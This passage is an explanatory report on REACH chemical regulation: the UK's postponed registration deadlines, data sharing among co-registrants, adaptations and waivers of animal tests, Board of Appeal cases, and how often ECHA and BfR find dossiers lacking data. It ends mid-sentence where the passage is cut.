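Britain ran a second transition after Brexit and later postponed its deadlines. Great Britain left the EU system on 31 December 2020 and started UK REACH, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) runs. Northern Ireland stayed under the EU rules. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, according to *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the UK environment ministry. HSE did not receive the data behind those registrations.

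To avoid halting the market, the government recognised British companies' existing EU registrations, a process it calls "grandfathering". HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)* lists what a company must first provide: proof of its EU registration, the identities of the company and the substance, and basic information on how the company makes the substance and what people use it for. HSE then issues a UK registration number free of charge, and the company can provide the hazard data later.

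The government has postponed the date for that data three times:

| Dates set in | Highest tonnages and worst known hazards | 100 tonnes or more | 1 tonne or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 | October 2021 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 |

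The latest dates are now law. Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) confirmed the government's plan in December 2025. Both Houses of Parliament approved *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), a minister signed them on 16 July, and they came into force on 6 August. The last group of chemicals will have been on sale under UK REACH for almost eleven years before their data are due, about as long as the EU gave companies that often had to commission new studies.

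The delay is mainly about money, because British companies often do not own the EU studies and would have to buy the right to use them or pay for new ones. Defra puts the one-off cost of full registration at about £2 billion, within a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion. The government decided to design a cheaper system first, then needed more time to finish the design. Of the 210 organisations and companies that answered its 2025 consultation, 205 ranked keeping the existing deadlines last. Most were businesses that would have to pay, and only three were non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

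About 70% of respondents ranked first an option that ran until April 2033, while the NGOs preferred one that ended in April 2031. The government chose dates that run from October 2029 to October 2031. The start is six months later than under either alternative, so the most hazardous and highest-volume substances got the longest extension on offer. Defra argued that a later start reduced the risk that companies would have to register before the new system was ready.

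Under the planned system, companies will submit their conclusions about a substance's hazards, and HSE will be able to demand the underlying data if it needs them. The minister told the House of Lords that this would cut the cost by around 70% (Westminster Brief, *REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). One peer asked what the "endgame" was, noting that the legislation would not come until the following year.

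The case for waiting is stronger in Britain than it was in the EU. The substances already have EU registrations, many of the data are on ECHA's website, and British suppliers still have to provide safety data sheets. Most respondents to the consultation thought that a delay would not significantly reduce protection. But at the end of 2025, most dossiers in HSE's own database contained little data, so HSE limited its compliance checks to substances that had never had an EU registration. It had received 116 of these and checked 51. Defra itself says that UK REACH has operated much more slowly than the EU system.

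"No data, no market" remains the "bedrock" of UK REACH, according to Defra, and British companies formally comply with it because they hold registration numbers. The 2026 regulations also moved HSE's deadlines for checking at least 20% of the dossiers in each group. The last deadline is now 27 October 2036.

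## Joint registration and data sharing among competitors

By the 2018 deadline, an average of about four companies had registered each substance. Companies that register the same substance often compete for the same customers, but REACH requires them to share hazard data and submit most of it jointly, under the principle of "one substance, one registration". Each company still files its own dossier and receives its own registration number.

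### Who files what

Under Article 11 of REACH, companies registering the same substance file some information jointly and some separately. One company, the lead registrant, first files the classification and labelling, the study summaries and any testing proposals, with the agreement of the others. Each company then files its identity and the composition, manufacturing method, quantity and uses of its own version of the substance. The companies can decide whether to file the chemical safety report jointly or separately. The other companies, called members, may not make or import the substance if ECHA has objected to the lead's registration, even if their own files are in order.

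REACH has no rule for choosing the lead registrant. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) explains that the role brings no privileges and no duty to do all the work. Some groups form a consortium or hire a consultancy, but a company can register without joining a consortium.

### From inquiry to registration

Until 2018, companies with existing substances found each other through the forums set up after pre-registration. Every newcomer now follows the same steps:

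1. **Inquiry.** The company tells ECHA who it is, what the substance is and which requirements would call for new studies. ECHA replies with the contact details of existing registrants and of others who plan to register. It also lists the data already on file and their age. The company may not start a new test on vertebrates before it has this answer.
2. **Sameness.** The companies compare the composition of their products, including purity and impurities, and decide whether they make the same substance. ECHA puts them in touch but leaves the decision to them.
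3. **Cost sharing.** The newcomer must request any existing vertebrate study that it needs, and may request other studies. The existing registrants have to share whatever it requests. Both sides must make "every effort" to agree on the terms.
4. **Letter of access.** The newcomer pays its share and receives permission to refer to the full laboratory reports. According to the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, companies share most data through such letters and do not hand over the reports themselves.
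5. **Joint submission.** The newcomer receives an electronic token, joins the lead's submission and files its own part. If the shared data are less than 12 years old, an existing registrant can ask for the newcomer to wait four more months before starting production. ECHA has no discretion to refuse.
6. **Dispute.** If the two sides have negotiated for at least a month without agreeing, the newcomer can turn to ECHA. The agency decides whether the newcomer may refer to the studies without the owner's permission, and the parties can appeal.

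The four-month wait lets an established company delay a competitor even after a successful negotiation. The newcomer has already paid its share of the tests by then, though the wait may partly compensate the established company for having paid first.

### What counts as a fair price

REACH originally said little about price beyond requiring that costs be "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory". After the 2010 and 2013 deadlines, the Commission concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that small and medium-sized firms had suffered most. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) therefore set more detailed rules:

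- The agreement must list the cost of each study and the requirement it meets. It must also list and justify administrative costs.
- A company pays only for information that it needs for its own registration. This applies to administrative costs too.
- When another company joins, those that have already paid get part of their money back.
- If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares.
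- They must record further costs every year and keep the records for at least 12 years.

Companies with older agreements could waive the itemised list and the refunds if they all consented, but a newcomer can insist on both. ECHA gives examples of what the three principles rule out. It is unfair to charge one newcomer the whole cost of a study that several companies use. A single unexplained fee for the whole data package is not transparent, and a discount for early registrants discriminates against later ones. The seller may not ask for a deposit before showing the itemised costs, and companies must not profit from sharing data.

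Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, other companies may use it free of charge, though only to register under REACH. A study from 1985 but first submitted in 2010 therefore became free in 2022. Studies first submitted by the 2013 deadline have been free since 2025 at the latest, and those submitted by the 2018 deadline will be free by 2030. A company that enters the market now may therefore pay much less for data than its established competitors did. It still has to check whether the old summaries meet current requirements, and it may owe a share of the administrative costs.

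### A worked example

In this fictional example, five companies register the same solvent. Company A owns a 90-day rat study, which the group values at €180,000. REACH requires that study from companies that make or import at least 100 tonnes a year, so at first only A, B and C need it.

| Company | Tonnes a year | Initial share | Share after D grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | €60,000 | €45,000 |
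| B | 1,500 | €60,000 | €45,000 |
| C | 300 | €60,000 | €45,000 |
| D | 40, later 120 | €0 | €45,000 |
| E | 5 | €0 | €0 |

B and C each pay A €60,000, which leaves A with a net cost of €60,000. Three years later D's output rises to 120 tonnes, so D needs the study too. D pays €45,000, and A, B and C get €15,000 each. If more than 12 years have gone by since A filed the summary when E's output passes 100 tonnes, E can use the study for free.

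Equal shares may still seem unfair to C. Its initial €60,000 is €200 per tonne of annual production, compared with €30 for A. If the three companies divided the cost by volume, C would pay only about €14,200. ECHA accepts that volume can be a fairer basis when companies' sales differ greatly. But competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their output, so they may have to use broad tonnage bands or give their figures to an independent third party.

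The €180,000 figure can also be disputed. The group can start from the original laboratory invoice or from the price of repeating the test today. It can then add the cost of preparing samples and, in some cases, a premium for the risk that the test might have failed, and make a deduction if the laboratory did not follow good laboratory practice, the official quality standard for such studies. In one of ECHA's fictional examples, two reports on the same property are valued at €173,350 and €147,280.

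A study's value also depends on its reliability score, which runs from 1 ("reliable without restrictions") to 4 (too little detail to judge). ECHA recommends that companies pay for a study used on its own only if it scores 1 or 2. It suggests that the owner score the study first, so the first scorer may work for the company that will be paid for it. ECHA suggests that the other members then review the score, with an outside expert if they disagree.

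### What sharing saves

In the example, four companies need the 90-day study. Separate tests would have used four sets of rats and cost €720,000 instead of €180,000. Sharing saves less when only one company is in a high tonnage band, and nothing when a substance has a single registrant. It is also largely limited to data on the same substance. A company that owns a study on a closely related chemical does not have to share it unless someone has already used it to register the substance. ECHA encourages companies to share these studies anyway, because toxicologists can sometimes use results from one chemical to predict the effects of another.

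Joint registration also saves the regulator work. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that ECHA's 190 comprehensive compliance checks in 2025 covered more than 1,170 dossiers, or about six per check. If every company had filed its own studies, the same number of checks would have covered far fewer registrants.

The duty to share continues after registration. When ECHA orders a new test, it addresses the decision to all the registrants that owe the information. If they do not agree in time on who will run the test, the agency picks one. The company that runs it must give the others the full report and can claim an equal share of the cost from each. If one member refuses to pay, the rest can each file the study separately instead of adding it to the joint file. The member that refused then lacks the required data, and national authorities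 can take action against it.

### How one weak file affects every member

Companies that register jointly share the lead registrant's mistakes as well as the costs. Suppose the lead leaves out a prenatal toxicity study and gives a reason that the law does not accept. Every member in a tonnage band that requires the study now has a deficient registration, including members that paid in full and never saw the reason. Each member is legally responsible for what the lead submits on its behalf, but one new study can correct the deficiency for the whole group.

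Deficiency rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether they refer to substances or registrations. A deficient joint registration with a lead registrant and 50 other members counts as one deficient substance but 51 deficient registrations, if all of the companies owe the missing data.

ECHA tells members to assess the quality of the data they buy. It advises them not to accept a token alone, and says they should receive at least the results they have paid for or a copy of the study summaries. A large chemical company can give these to its toxicologists. A paint firm that imports 15 tonnes of a pigment may employ none, and would have to pay a consultant to judge whether a 28-day study was sound. It has little reason to do so if it receives the registration number either way.

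A firm can learn little about the quality of the studies from the price of a letter of access. A letter may be expensive because the studies are better, or because fewer companies share the cost. ECHA says that there is no single standard method for sharing costs fairly, and that prices for two substances can be compared only by considering all the circumstances of each. ECHA's template for requesting itemised costs helps a small firm find out what it is paying for, but the firm would still need scientific advice to judge whether the studies are good.

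### Whether members register the same substance

Shared data are useful only if they describe what each member sells. ECHA gives the example of two manufacturers with sound studies of nominally the same substance. One study points to a hazard and the other does not, because the production processes leave different impurities. Neither company can rely on the other's result for that hazard.

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017), a report by the German institute BfR, compared the substance described in lead registrations with the one in the corresponding member registrations, using files submitted by July 2015. It assessed three groups separately: substances with one main constituent, substances with several, and substances of unknown or variable composition, such as complex reaction products. It also compared the material tested in the key studies with the registered substance,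 because a sound study of a different substance is of little use.

Whether two companies' substances are the same is easiest to judge when there is one main constituent, though a small impurity can still matter if it is very toxic. It is harder to judge for a reaction product whose composition varies. If a member's description differs from the lead's, the member may have described the same chemical badly, but an official cannot tell from the dossiers whether the lead's studies apply to the member's product.

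The incentives probably make the problem worse. A newcomer that accepts a doubtful match can buy a letter of access instead of paying for its own tests, and existing registrants save money because another member reduces everyone's share of the cost. ECHA handles most inquiries using the identification numbers that companies supply, and looks further into the composition only when it considers this necessary.

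### Leaving the joint file

Under Article 11(3), a company can submit some or all of the shared information separately if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive, if it would reveal trade secrets and cause substantial commercial harm, or if the company disagrees with the lead's choice of data. The company must explain its reason in the dossier. It formally remains part of the joint submission, may still owe some administrative costs, and must share its own studies with other registrants who request them.

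This opt-out protects a company that has better studies than the lead registrant or faces an unreasonable bill. It also lets a company save money by replacing the group's studies with weaker evidence, and the completeness check does little to prevent this.

In 2025 ECHA made these companies one of the targets of its compliance checks. It examined 13 separate dossiers, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them deficient, CIRS Group reports. The sample is small, and if ECHA picked dossiers that already looked doubtful, the deficiency rate for all separate filings could be much lower. The companies might not have had better data if they had stayed in the joint registrations, since those files may have had gaps too. Still, so many failures suggest that few of the 13 dossiers were filed separately in order to submit better evidence.

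## Adaptations and waivers that replace standard studies

Companies that register a chemical may replace a standard study with other evidence, or omit the information, if they can justify doing so. Both are called adaptations under REACH, and an omission is also called a waiver. Across the whole register, companies use adaptations more often than standard studies.

### Why the law allows departures

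REACH allows adaptations mainly to spare animals. Humane World for Animals (2026), an animal-welfare group, notes that Article 25 lets companies test on vertebrates only as a last resort. *Article 13* (reachonline.eu) also requires companies to generate information on human toxicity "whenever possible" by other means, such as cell-based tests, computer models or data on related substances. Adaptations also save money and avoid some standard studies that would add little to what toxicologists already know.

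But every omitted study also removes a direct measurement of what the substance does, so the law sets conditions for omitting one. Fasey and Bolzonello (2020), in *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal*, explain that there are two sets of conditions. Specific rules appear in column 2 of the tables in Annexes VII to X, beside the study they modify. General rules, which apply to any study, are in Annex XI.

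### The eight routes

Under the Column 2 rules, a company can skip the 90-day study if a reliable 28-day study has shown severe toxicity and the company can use it to estimate the longer-term no-effect level. It can also skip the reproductive studies on a known genotoxic carcinogen, a substance that causes cancer by damaging DNA, if suitable protective measures are in place. Column 2 can also require extra studies. For example, a company making 50 tonnes a year must propose a 90-day study if people's exposure is long and frequent enough and other data suggest a danger that a short study would miss.

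*Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) tightened several of these rules from January 2022. Companies could previously argue that a substance would not build up in living things because it dissolves more readily in water than in fat. That argument is no longer enough on its own for surface-active substances, such as detergent ingredients, because solubility in fat is not the only property that makes them accumulate.

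**Existing data.** An old study can replace a new one even if the laboratory did not follow today's test methods. *Annex XI* (2006) requires it to cover the main things the modern test would measure, last about as long or longer, and be adequately documented. A 90-day rat study from 1979 might qualify in place of a modern 90-day study, but a six-week study would be too short. Since the 2021 amendment, companies cannot use this route for data generated after May 2008. They must also consider records of human exposure, such as studies of factory workers, and judge whether each study followed enough people for long enough.

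In a **weight-of-evidence** adaptation, a company combines several independent sources, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a 28-day rat study of a solvent, health records of exposed workers and a cell-based test for liver damage might together replace the 90-day study, but the company must explain how they cover what that study would have shown. If the evidence is sufficient, the company must not run further vertebrate tests for that requirement.

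**Computer prediction.** A structure-activity model, or QSAR, predicts a property of a molecule from its structure. For the prediction to replace a study, the model must have been shown to be scientifically valid, and the substance must fall within its "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which the model works. A model built on simple alcohols might predict how toxic another simple alcohol is to fish, but it would be no use for a tin compound.

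A positive result from a cell-based (*in vitro*) test can indicate a danger, but after a negative result the company must normally still run the standard study, unless scientists have formally validated the method and the result is good enough for classification or risk assessment. A liver-cell test, for instance, might miss harm from a substance that becomes toxic only after another organ has converted it. For skin and eye irritation and skin allergy, cell-based tests are now the standard requirement, so using them there is not an adaptation.

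In **read-across**, a company predicts the properties of its substance from studies of a similar one. The two may share a chemical group, come from the same precursors, break down into similar products, or belong to a series in which potency changes in a regular way. For example, if the body quickly converts two solvents into the same acid, a study of one may show what the other does. An AI developer that relied on an earlier model's test results for a new model would be making a similar argument.

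A company may omit a test if the substance's properties make it technically impossible to perform. For example, a company cannot test a powder on fish if the powder catches fire in water.

**Low exposure.** A company may omit reproductive screening and the studies in Annexes IX and X if almost nobody comes into contact with the substance. Below 100 tonnes, it may also omit the 28-day study. It must assess exposure over the substance's whole life cycle and show that exposure is absent or insignificant and far below a suitable no-effect level, that it handles the substance under strictly controlled conditions throughout, or that the substance is permanently embedded in a finished object.

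The option based on a no-effect level is narrower than it looks. A company cannot use a level from a 28-day study to justify omitting the 90-day study, or one from reproductive screening to justify omitting the prenatal study. Yet companies that lack the longer study often have only the shorter one.

Fasey and Bolzonello describe two cases in which a company could not use this route. The company had registered substances used only in cosmetics and argued that it could not be required to test them on animals because EU cosmetics law bans such tests. ECHA's Board of Appeal held that the company could have omitted the tests only if users of the finished cosmetics were the only people exposed. Workers were potentially exposed during manufacture, so the company had to supply the studies.

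### How often companies use each route

ECHA reports every three years on how companies have met the data requirements. Its 2023 report, *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation*, covers 12,439 substances registered by July 2022. The next edition, published in June 2026, extends the coverage to July 2025. CIRS's *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* summarises it.

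| How companies met a requirement | To July 2022 | To July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard study | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Read-across | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Waiver | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Computer prediction | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| All adaptations above | 36.8% | 36.7% |

These are averages over all the properties ECHA tracked. In the 2022 data, another 28.8% of cases had no mandatory requirement, often because the tonnage was too low. Excluding those cases, companies used adaptations for about 52% of requirements and standard studies for about 43%. ECHA's text puts the 2022 total for adaptations at 32.7%, apparently because it left out weight of evidence.

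ECHA has no separate category for existing data or cell-based tests. Its "waiver" category covers any justification for omitting data, so these figures don't show how many companies relied on low exposure and how many on a column 2 rule.

Companies rely on adaptations most at high tonnages:

| Highest annex that applies | Substances, July 2022 | Standard study | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII (1 to 10 tonnes) | 4,901 | 25.4% | about 20% |
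| VIII (10 to 100 tonnes) | 2,857 | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| IX (100 to 1,000 tonnes) | 2,346 | 36.5% | 50.1% |
| X (1,000 tonnes or more) | 2,335 | 33.0% | 59.4% |

The long animal studies required at higher tonnages are the hardest to replace convincingly. Across the 12,439 substances, the pattern differs by property:

- For acute toxicity, more than half of the substances had a reliable standard study. About 70% of the acute toxicity studies in the database predate 2009.
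- For repeated-dose toxicity, about 30% had a standard study and about 30% an adaptation.
- For long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas, and for bioaccumulation, waivers were the most common adaptation.
- For the more complex properties generally, read-across was the most common.

Between 2019 and 2022, the share of standard studies rose for some of the long tests, by up to 7.9 percentage points for prenatal toxicity and 6.6 points for repeated-dose studies of 90 days or longer among substances in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band. ECHA attributes this largely to its own decisions, which led companies to replace poor adaptations with experiments. Some of the increase may only reflect better software for recognising which substance a laboratory tested.

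### What ECHA requires of a read-across

A read-across requires more than similar structure. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2022) derives three conditions from Annex XI: the substances have similar structures, their properties are likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern, and the similar structure is the reason. According to ECHA's *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across*, the company should explain how and why structure produces the similarity. It must also summarise each borrowed study in detail and support its explanation with data. It can get such data from a bridging study, in which a laboratory runs the same short test on both substances and compares the results. ECHA's published assessment framework separates claims that two substances turn into the same compound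 from claims that different compounds have the same effect, and assessors grade each element of the argument.

### Two rejected cases

The 2022 decision concerned butyl glycollate, which Celanese's German subsidiary had registered in October 2010 at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. ECHA found in 2016 that the dossier lacked a prenatal toxicity study in a second species and the extended study of reproduction.

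Celanese claimed that it did not need to run the two studies. It argued that the body quickly turns butyl glycollate into glycolic acid, as it does with ethylene glycol, for which reproductive data already existed. ECHA initially called this plausible, but Denmark objected that the scientific justification was insufficient. The July 2017 decision gave Celanese until 21 January 2020 to supply the studies or a better-supported adaptation. The adaptation would need more data on how the body breaks down butyl glycollate, and evidence that exposure to the unchanged substance inside the body was negligible.

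Four days before the deadline, Celanese filed a new laboratory study on rat tissue. It reported that liver tissue broke down half of the butyl glycollate in 24 minutes and all of it within three hours. The gut samples did not break it down, but Celanese considered that irrelevant because the breakdown happens in the liver.

ECHA rejected the adaptation in January 2021 because it was not convinced that the substance broke down fast enough. At a half-life of 24 minutes, about 18% of the substance would be intact after an hour. If some of that reached a fetus, studies of ethylene glycol could not show what the intact substance would do.

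Celanese appealed, arguing that ECHA should have asked whether exposure to the unchanged substance was too low to matter, rather than whether there was any at all. It also argued that ECHA had ignored animal studies of butyl glycollate itself, including a 90-day study. In August 2022, almost 12 years after registration, the Board found no error on either point, or in ECHA's view that Celanese had not shown rapid breakdown. Celanese had asked for another 36 months to supply the studies if it lost.

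In the other case, a company answered a rejected adaptation with a new one. According to the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), the Italian firm Polynt registered an ester in December 2014, also in the top tonnage band, and used read-across in place of the 90-day study. ECHA rejected the read-across in December 2017 and set a deadline of 3 January 2019. On that day, Polynt submitted an updated read-across instead of the study.

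ECHA wrote in February 2019 that the new version was also inadequately justified. In May, Polynt reported that it had stopped making the substance, and it later explained that a fire had shut down its supplier of a raw material. ECHA formally rejected the update in June 2020. The Board dismissed Polynt's appeal in November 2021, nearly seven years after registration, holding that the company still had to provide the information even though production had ended.

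### The dispute over animal testing

ECHA wrote in 2023 that companies' adaptations often do not meet the law's conditions and are too weak to guarantee that people can use chemicals safely. It singled out read-across for low quality. Its count of the routes does not assess quality, so the 36.8% figure does not show how many adaptations are unsound.

Like ECHA, the environmental and health groups HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust blame adaptations for much of the non-compliance in the register (*Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI*, 2025). They are particularly worried about claims that a substance is harmless, because a cell culture may lack the enzymes that make the substance toxic, or miss a brief period in development when an organism is vulnerable. They also distrust waivers based on low exposure, because dossiers generally contain poor information on uses.

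They were responding to changes that the European Commission had discussed with national authorities in April 2025. One would have removed the rule that companies must normally confirm a negative cell-based result with the standard test. Another would have deleted the explicit condition that replacement data be adequate for classification or risk assessment. The groups opposed both. They argued that if a negative cell test were enough to clear a substance, a positive one should be enough to classify it as dangerous. EU law currently allows that only for a few hazards. They did support the Commission's plan to make companies document read-across more clearly.

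Animal-welfare groups make the opposite complaint. Humane World for Animals says animal testing is still a first resort in many cases because regulators rigidly enforce long lists of required tests. PETA's *Report Shows Progress on Chemical Tests* cites the acute fish test, in which laboratories expose fish to a chemical for 96 hours and count the deaths. Computer methods and tests on fish cells exist as alternatives, but PETA says few companies use them, partly because they fear regulators will reject the results.

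The butyl glycollate case gives some support to industry's version of this complaint. In 2017 ECHA asked for evidence that exposure to the unchanged substance was negligible, but in the appeal it defended requiring Celanese to rule out such exposure entirely. A laboratory can show that a quantity is below its detection limit, but can hardly show that it is zero. ECHA's stricter position is easier to defend for harm to a fetus, where a short exposure at the wrong time may be enough. Even so, a company that had planned its study to show "negligible" exposure could reasonably feel that the requirement had changed.

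Critics also question the animal tests against which ECHA measures alternatives. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, argues that these tests became the norm without comprehensive validation. She cites research in which six common animal tests gave different results when repeated, and an analysis of 2,366 drugs which found that animal tests predicted toxicity in people barely better than chance. The drug finding may not carry over to industrial chemicals. If it does, it also undermines adaptations, because a company using read-across for a long-term effect usually relies on an animal study of another chemical. The criticism therefore supports methods based on human biology more than it supports the adaptations that companies use most.

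PETA and the three environmental and health groups agree on more than their language suggests. Both want EU legislators to write good non-animal methods into the standard requirements. The record on skin irritation suggests that this works. Cell-based tests became the default in 2016, and they made up 89% of the skin irritation and corrosion studies carried out from 2019 to 2022, compared with about 55% of all those carried out since 1990. When the law names a specific non-animal test, companies do not have to guess whether ECHA will accept it, and ECHA does not have to judge a separate justification for each substance.

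No comparable replacement exists yet for tests of reproductive toxicity or cancer. ECHA wrote in 2023 that a full phase-out of animal testing would have to cover such effects and protect people at least as well as the present system. The European Commission has adopted a plan to phase out animal tests in 15 areas, including industrial chemicals (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing*). Until new standard tests are ready, companies that want to avoid the long animal studies will have to argue case by case.

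### An adaptation stands until someone checks it

Under Annex XI, a registrant "may adapt" the standard tests without prior approval, and ECHA "may assess" the adaptation. ECHA staff now read some justifications when a company submits them, but they check only whether it has given a relevant reason, not whether the reason is sound.

ECHA has to examine every testing proposal, so a company that offers to run a 90-day study is certain to face scrutiny, while ECHA may never check a company's claim that the study is unnecessary. In July 2022 testing proposals made up 0.2% of the cases that ECHA counted, and adaptations made up 36.8%. The gap is partly because proposals drop out of the count once companies submit the results.

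Companies still do not decide alone which studies they must provide. Fasey and Bolzonello explain that ECHA can demand a standard study once it finds that an adaptation fails to meet the legal conditions, without having to prove that the substance is dangerous or the missing study worthwhile. For most requirements, the company then cannot argue that the test is disproportionate, and ECHA has no duty to improve a weak justification on the company's behalf. Weber and Lohmann, in *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers*, list adaptations for the longer studies among ECHA's criteria for choosing which dossiers to check.

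But these powers matter only once ECHA examines a dossier. Until then, invalid waivers can go unchallenged, as happened with long-term aquatic studies. Many companies treated these studies as necessary only if their own safety assessment called for them. In 2020 the Board of Appeal ruled that they are a standard requirement from 100 tonnes upwards, and companies registering new substances now waive them less often. The first large group of dossiers had arrived in 2010, so a mistaken reading of the law had kept data out of the register for up to a decade.

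The delay can also make a weak adaptation cheaper than the study it replaces. Suppose a 90-day study costs €180,000 and a consultant will write a read-across justification for €15,000. If ECHA has a one-in-five chance of checking the dossier, and would reject the argument four times out of five, the company has a 16% chance of having to pay for the study as well. Its expected cost is €15,000 plus 16% of €180,000, or €43,800. Without a penalty, a rejected company pays only for the study it should have run several years earlier. The two choices would cost the same only if it also had to pay a penalty of about €850,000.

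Many companies use adaptations because they are scientifically sound, and running a needless test would break the last-resort rule. But careless companies file the same kind of document as honest ones. Fasey and Bolzonello expect the threat of sanctions to stop companies from submitting one slightly improved adaptation after another, provided that national authorities impose those sanctions.

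## How many dossiers lack required data

No reliable figure exists for the share of all REACH dossiers that lack required data. By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 1,952 dossiers and found gaps in 69% of them serious enough to draft a decision, but it had chosen most of the 1,952 because something in them looked wrong. The German institute BfR examined a broader set of dossiers on high-volume chemicals. Its results imply that at least 61% of them had missing data or needed correction on at least one of eight properties.

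### What a compliance check covers

The completeness check on entry establishes only that a dossier has something relevant in every required place. In a compliance check, ECHA's experts judge whether the contents meet the legal requirements. Article 41 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the formal title of REACH, allows ECHA to examine any registration and verify that:

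- the data meet the requirements for the company's tonnage band;
- each adaptation follows the rules in the annexes;
- the chemical safety report meets the requirements, and the safety measures it proposes are adequate;
- a company that filed separately from a joint registration had an objective reason.

ECHA can limit a check to any of these points, such as the identity of the substance. If the dossier falls short, ECHA has 12 months from the start of the check to draft a decision ordering the company to supply what is missing. The draft then goes through the same rounds of comment as a decision on a testing proposal.

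### How ECHA picks dossiers

The law requires ECHA to give priority to dossiers filed separately from a joint registration, dossiers that do not meet Annex VII, and substances that Member States plan to evaluate. ECHA may also choose others, and it has changed its selection method over time.

From 2008 to 2010, ECHA selected dossiers through a mix of random selection, software screening and manual choice. It checked 105 dossiers and adopted 12 decisions. Over the next three years it relied more on software that searched for obvious gaps, and it made 1,464 checks. Many of these covered only one part of a dossier, and ECHA typically requested one or two items per decision. In 2014 it began to look for substances that may be dangerous and that people or the environment are significantly exposed to. It opens a check if the dossier for such a substance also seems to lack one of the eight key items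 on long-term hazards. ECHA now adopts fewer decisions but makes more requests in each, with an average of five in 2017.

The agency drops some dossiers before checking them. In 2017 it considered 315 and set 50 aside as low priority, three because exposure was low and the rest because the substance had low toxicity or mattered little for other reasons. A dossier with gaps can therefore go unchecked because its substance looks harmless.

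### Results to 2017

| Tonnes a year | Dossiers checked | Draft decision followed | Share with a draft decision | Share of the band's dossiers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1,350 | 934 | 69% | 7.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 430 | 332 | 77% | 3.8% |
| 10 to 100 | 71 | 45 | 63% | 1.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 101 | 31 | 31% | 1.5% |
| All | 1,952 | 1,342 | 69% | 4.6% |

These are ECHA's totals for all checks since it began, and they leave out intermediates and substances that companies had notified under the old law.

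A draft decision is an imperfect sign of a deficient dossier. ECHA closed 71 checks in 2017 without action, including some where it thought asking for more data would be disproportionate. Targeted checks can also miss gaps in the parts of a dossier that ECHA did not read. The share of checked dossiers with some gap was therefore probably higher than 69%. On the other hand, ECHA drops some drafts when relevant new data arrive or the registrant's circumstances change, and it dropped 38 in 2017.

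Dossiers often lacked the long and expensive studies. In its 151 draft decisions of 2017, ECHA made 128 requests for prenatal toxicity data, 102 for mutagenicity, 90 for reproductive toxicity, 86 for long-term toxicity to aquatic life and 71 for repeated-dose toxicity. ECHA had deliberately looked for gaps of this kind, so the list partly reflects its priorities.

### Why these rates do not describe the whole register

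In a hypothetical register of 1,000 dossiers, 400 have serious gaps. Screening software flags 200 of these, along with 60 of the 600 sound dossiers. The regulator checks all 260 and finds gaps in 200, or 77%. This matches ECHA's rate for the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, but the true rate in this register is 40%. Better software would raise the 77% even though the true rate stayed the same.

ECHA's own figures for 2017 show that the share of its checks leading to draft decisions depended heavily on which dossiers it checked. Draft decisions followed 138 of the 185 checks on substances it had given high priority (75%) and 13 of the other 37 checks (35%). The second group is small, and the two groups differ in other ways.

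The rate also changes from year to year. ECHA issued draft decisions after 168 of 183 checks in 2016, or 92%, and 151 of 222 in 2017, or 68%. Companies cannot have improved the whole register that much in a year, so most of the drop probably comes from which dossiers ECHA chose to check. ECHA warned against using the 2017 results directly as the compliance rate of all registrations.

Selection has less effect when a regulator checks a large share of the dossiers. Britain's HSE has checked 44% of the dossiers in its programme. It completed 13 checks in 2025, and six led to a draft decision. That is too few cases for a precise rate, but the result suggests serious gaps are common even among new substances, most of which are registered at low tonnages.

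ECHA could get an unbiased estimate of the deficiency rate by checking dossiers drawn at random. A sample of 100 would give the rate to within about ten percentage points. It would take 20 person-years if one employee can complete five checks a year, and would use between a third and a half of the checks ECHA now makes annually. The agency prefers to spend that time on substances that might be dangerous. This is probably the better way to protect people, but it means the public has no reliable measure of whether companies in general obey the rule.

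### BfR's audit of high-volume chemicals

BfR came closer to such a measure. Oertel and colleagues report on 1,814 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2014 for existing substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They used the lead registrant's dossier for joint registrations and the company's own dossier for individual ones. ECHA counted 2,495 substances in this tonnage band at the end of 2017, so the audit covered much of the band, and selection can have distorted its results much less than it distorts ECHA's.

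Over three rounds, BfR looked at eight endpoints: repeated-dose toxicity, mutagenicity, developmental toxicity, reproductive toxicity, breakdown by living organisms, breakdown by other processes, build-up in living things, and toxicity to wildlife.

1. **Screening (2014 to 2015).** BfR looked for standard studies, gaps and adaptations. Springer and colleagues published these results in 2015 as Part 1 of the audit. They found signs of missing or poor data, and frequent use of waivers and other adaptations.
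2. **Formal check (2015 to 2016).** The institute tested the adaptations against a set of formal criteria. This round produced 6,923 conclusions on single endpoints, including 1,133 on reproductive toxicity and 653 on mutagenicity.
3. **Refined check (2016 to 2017).** BfR's scientists examined some of the remaining cases in more depth, including those that combined several weak sources of evidence.

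After all three rounds, BfR had sorted the data for each endpoint into three groups:

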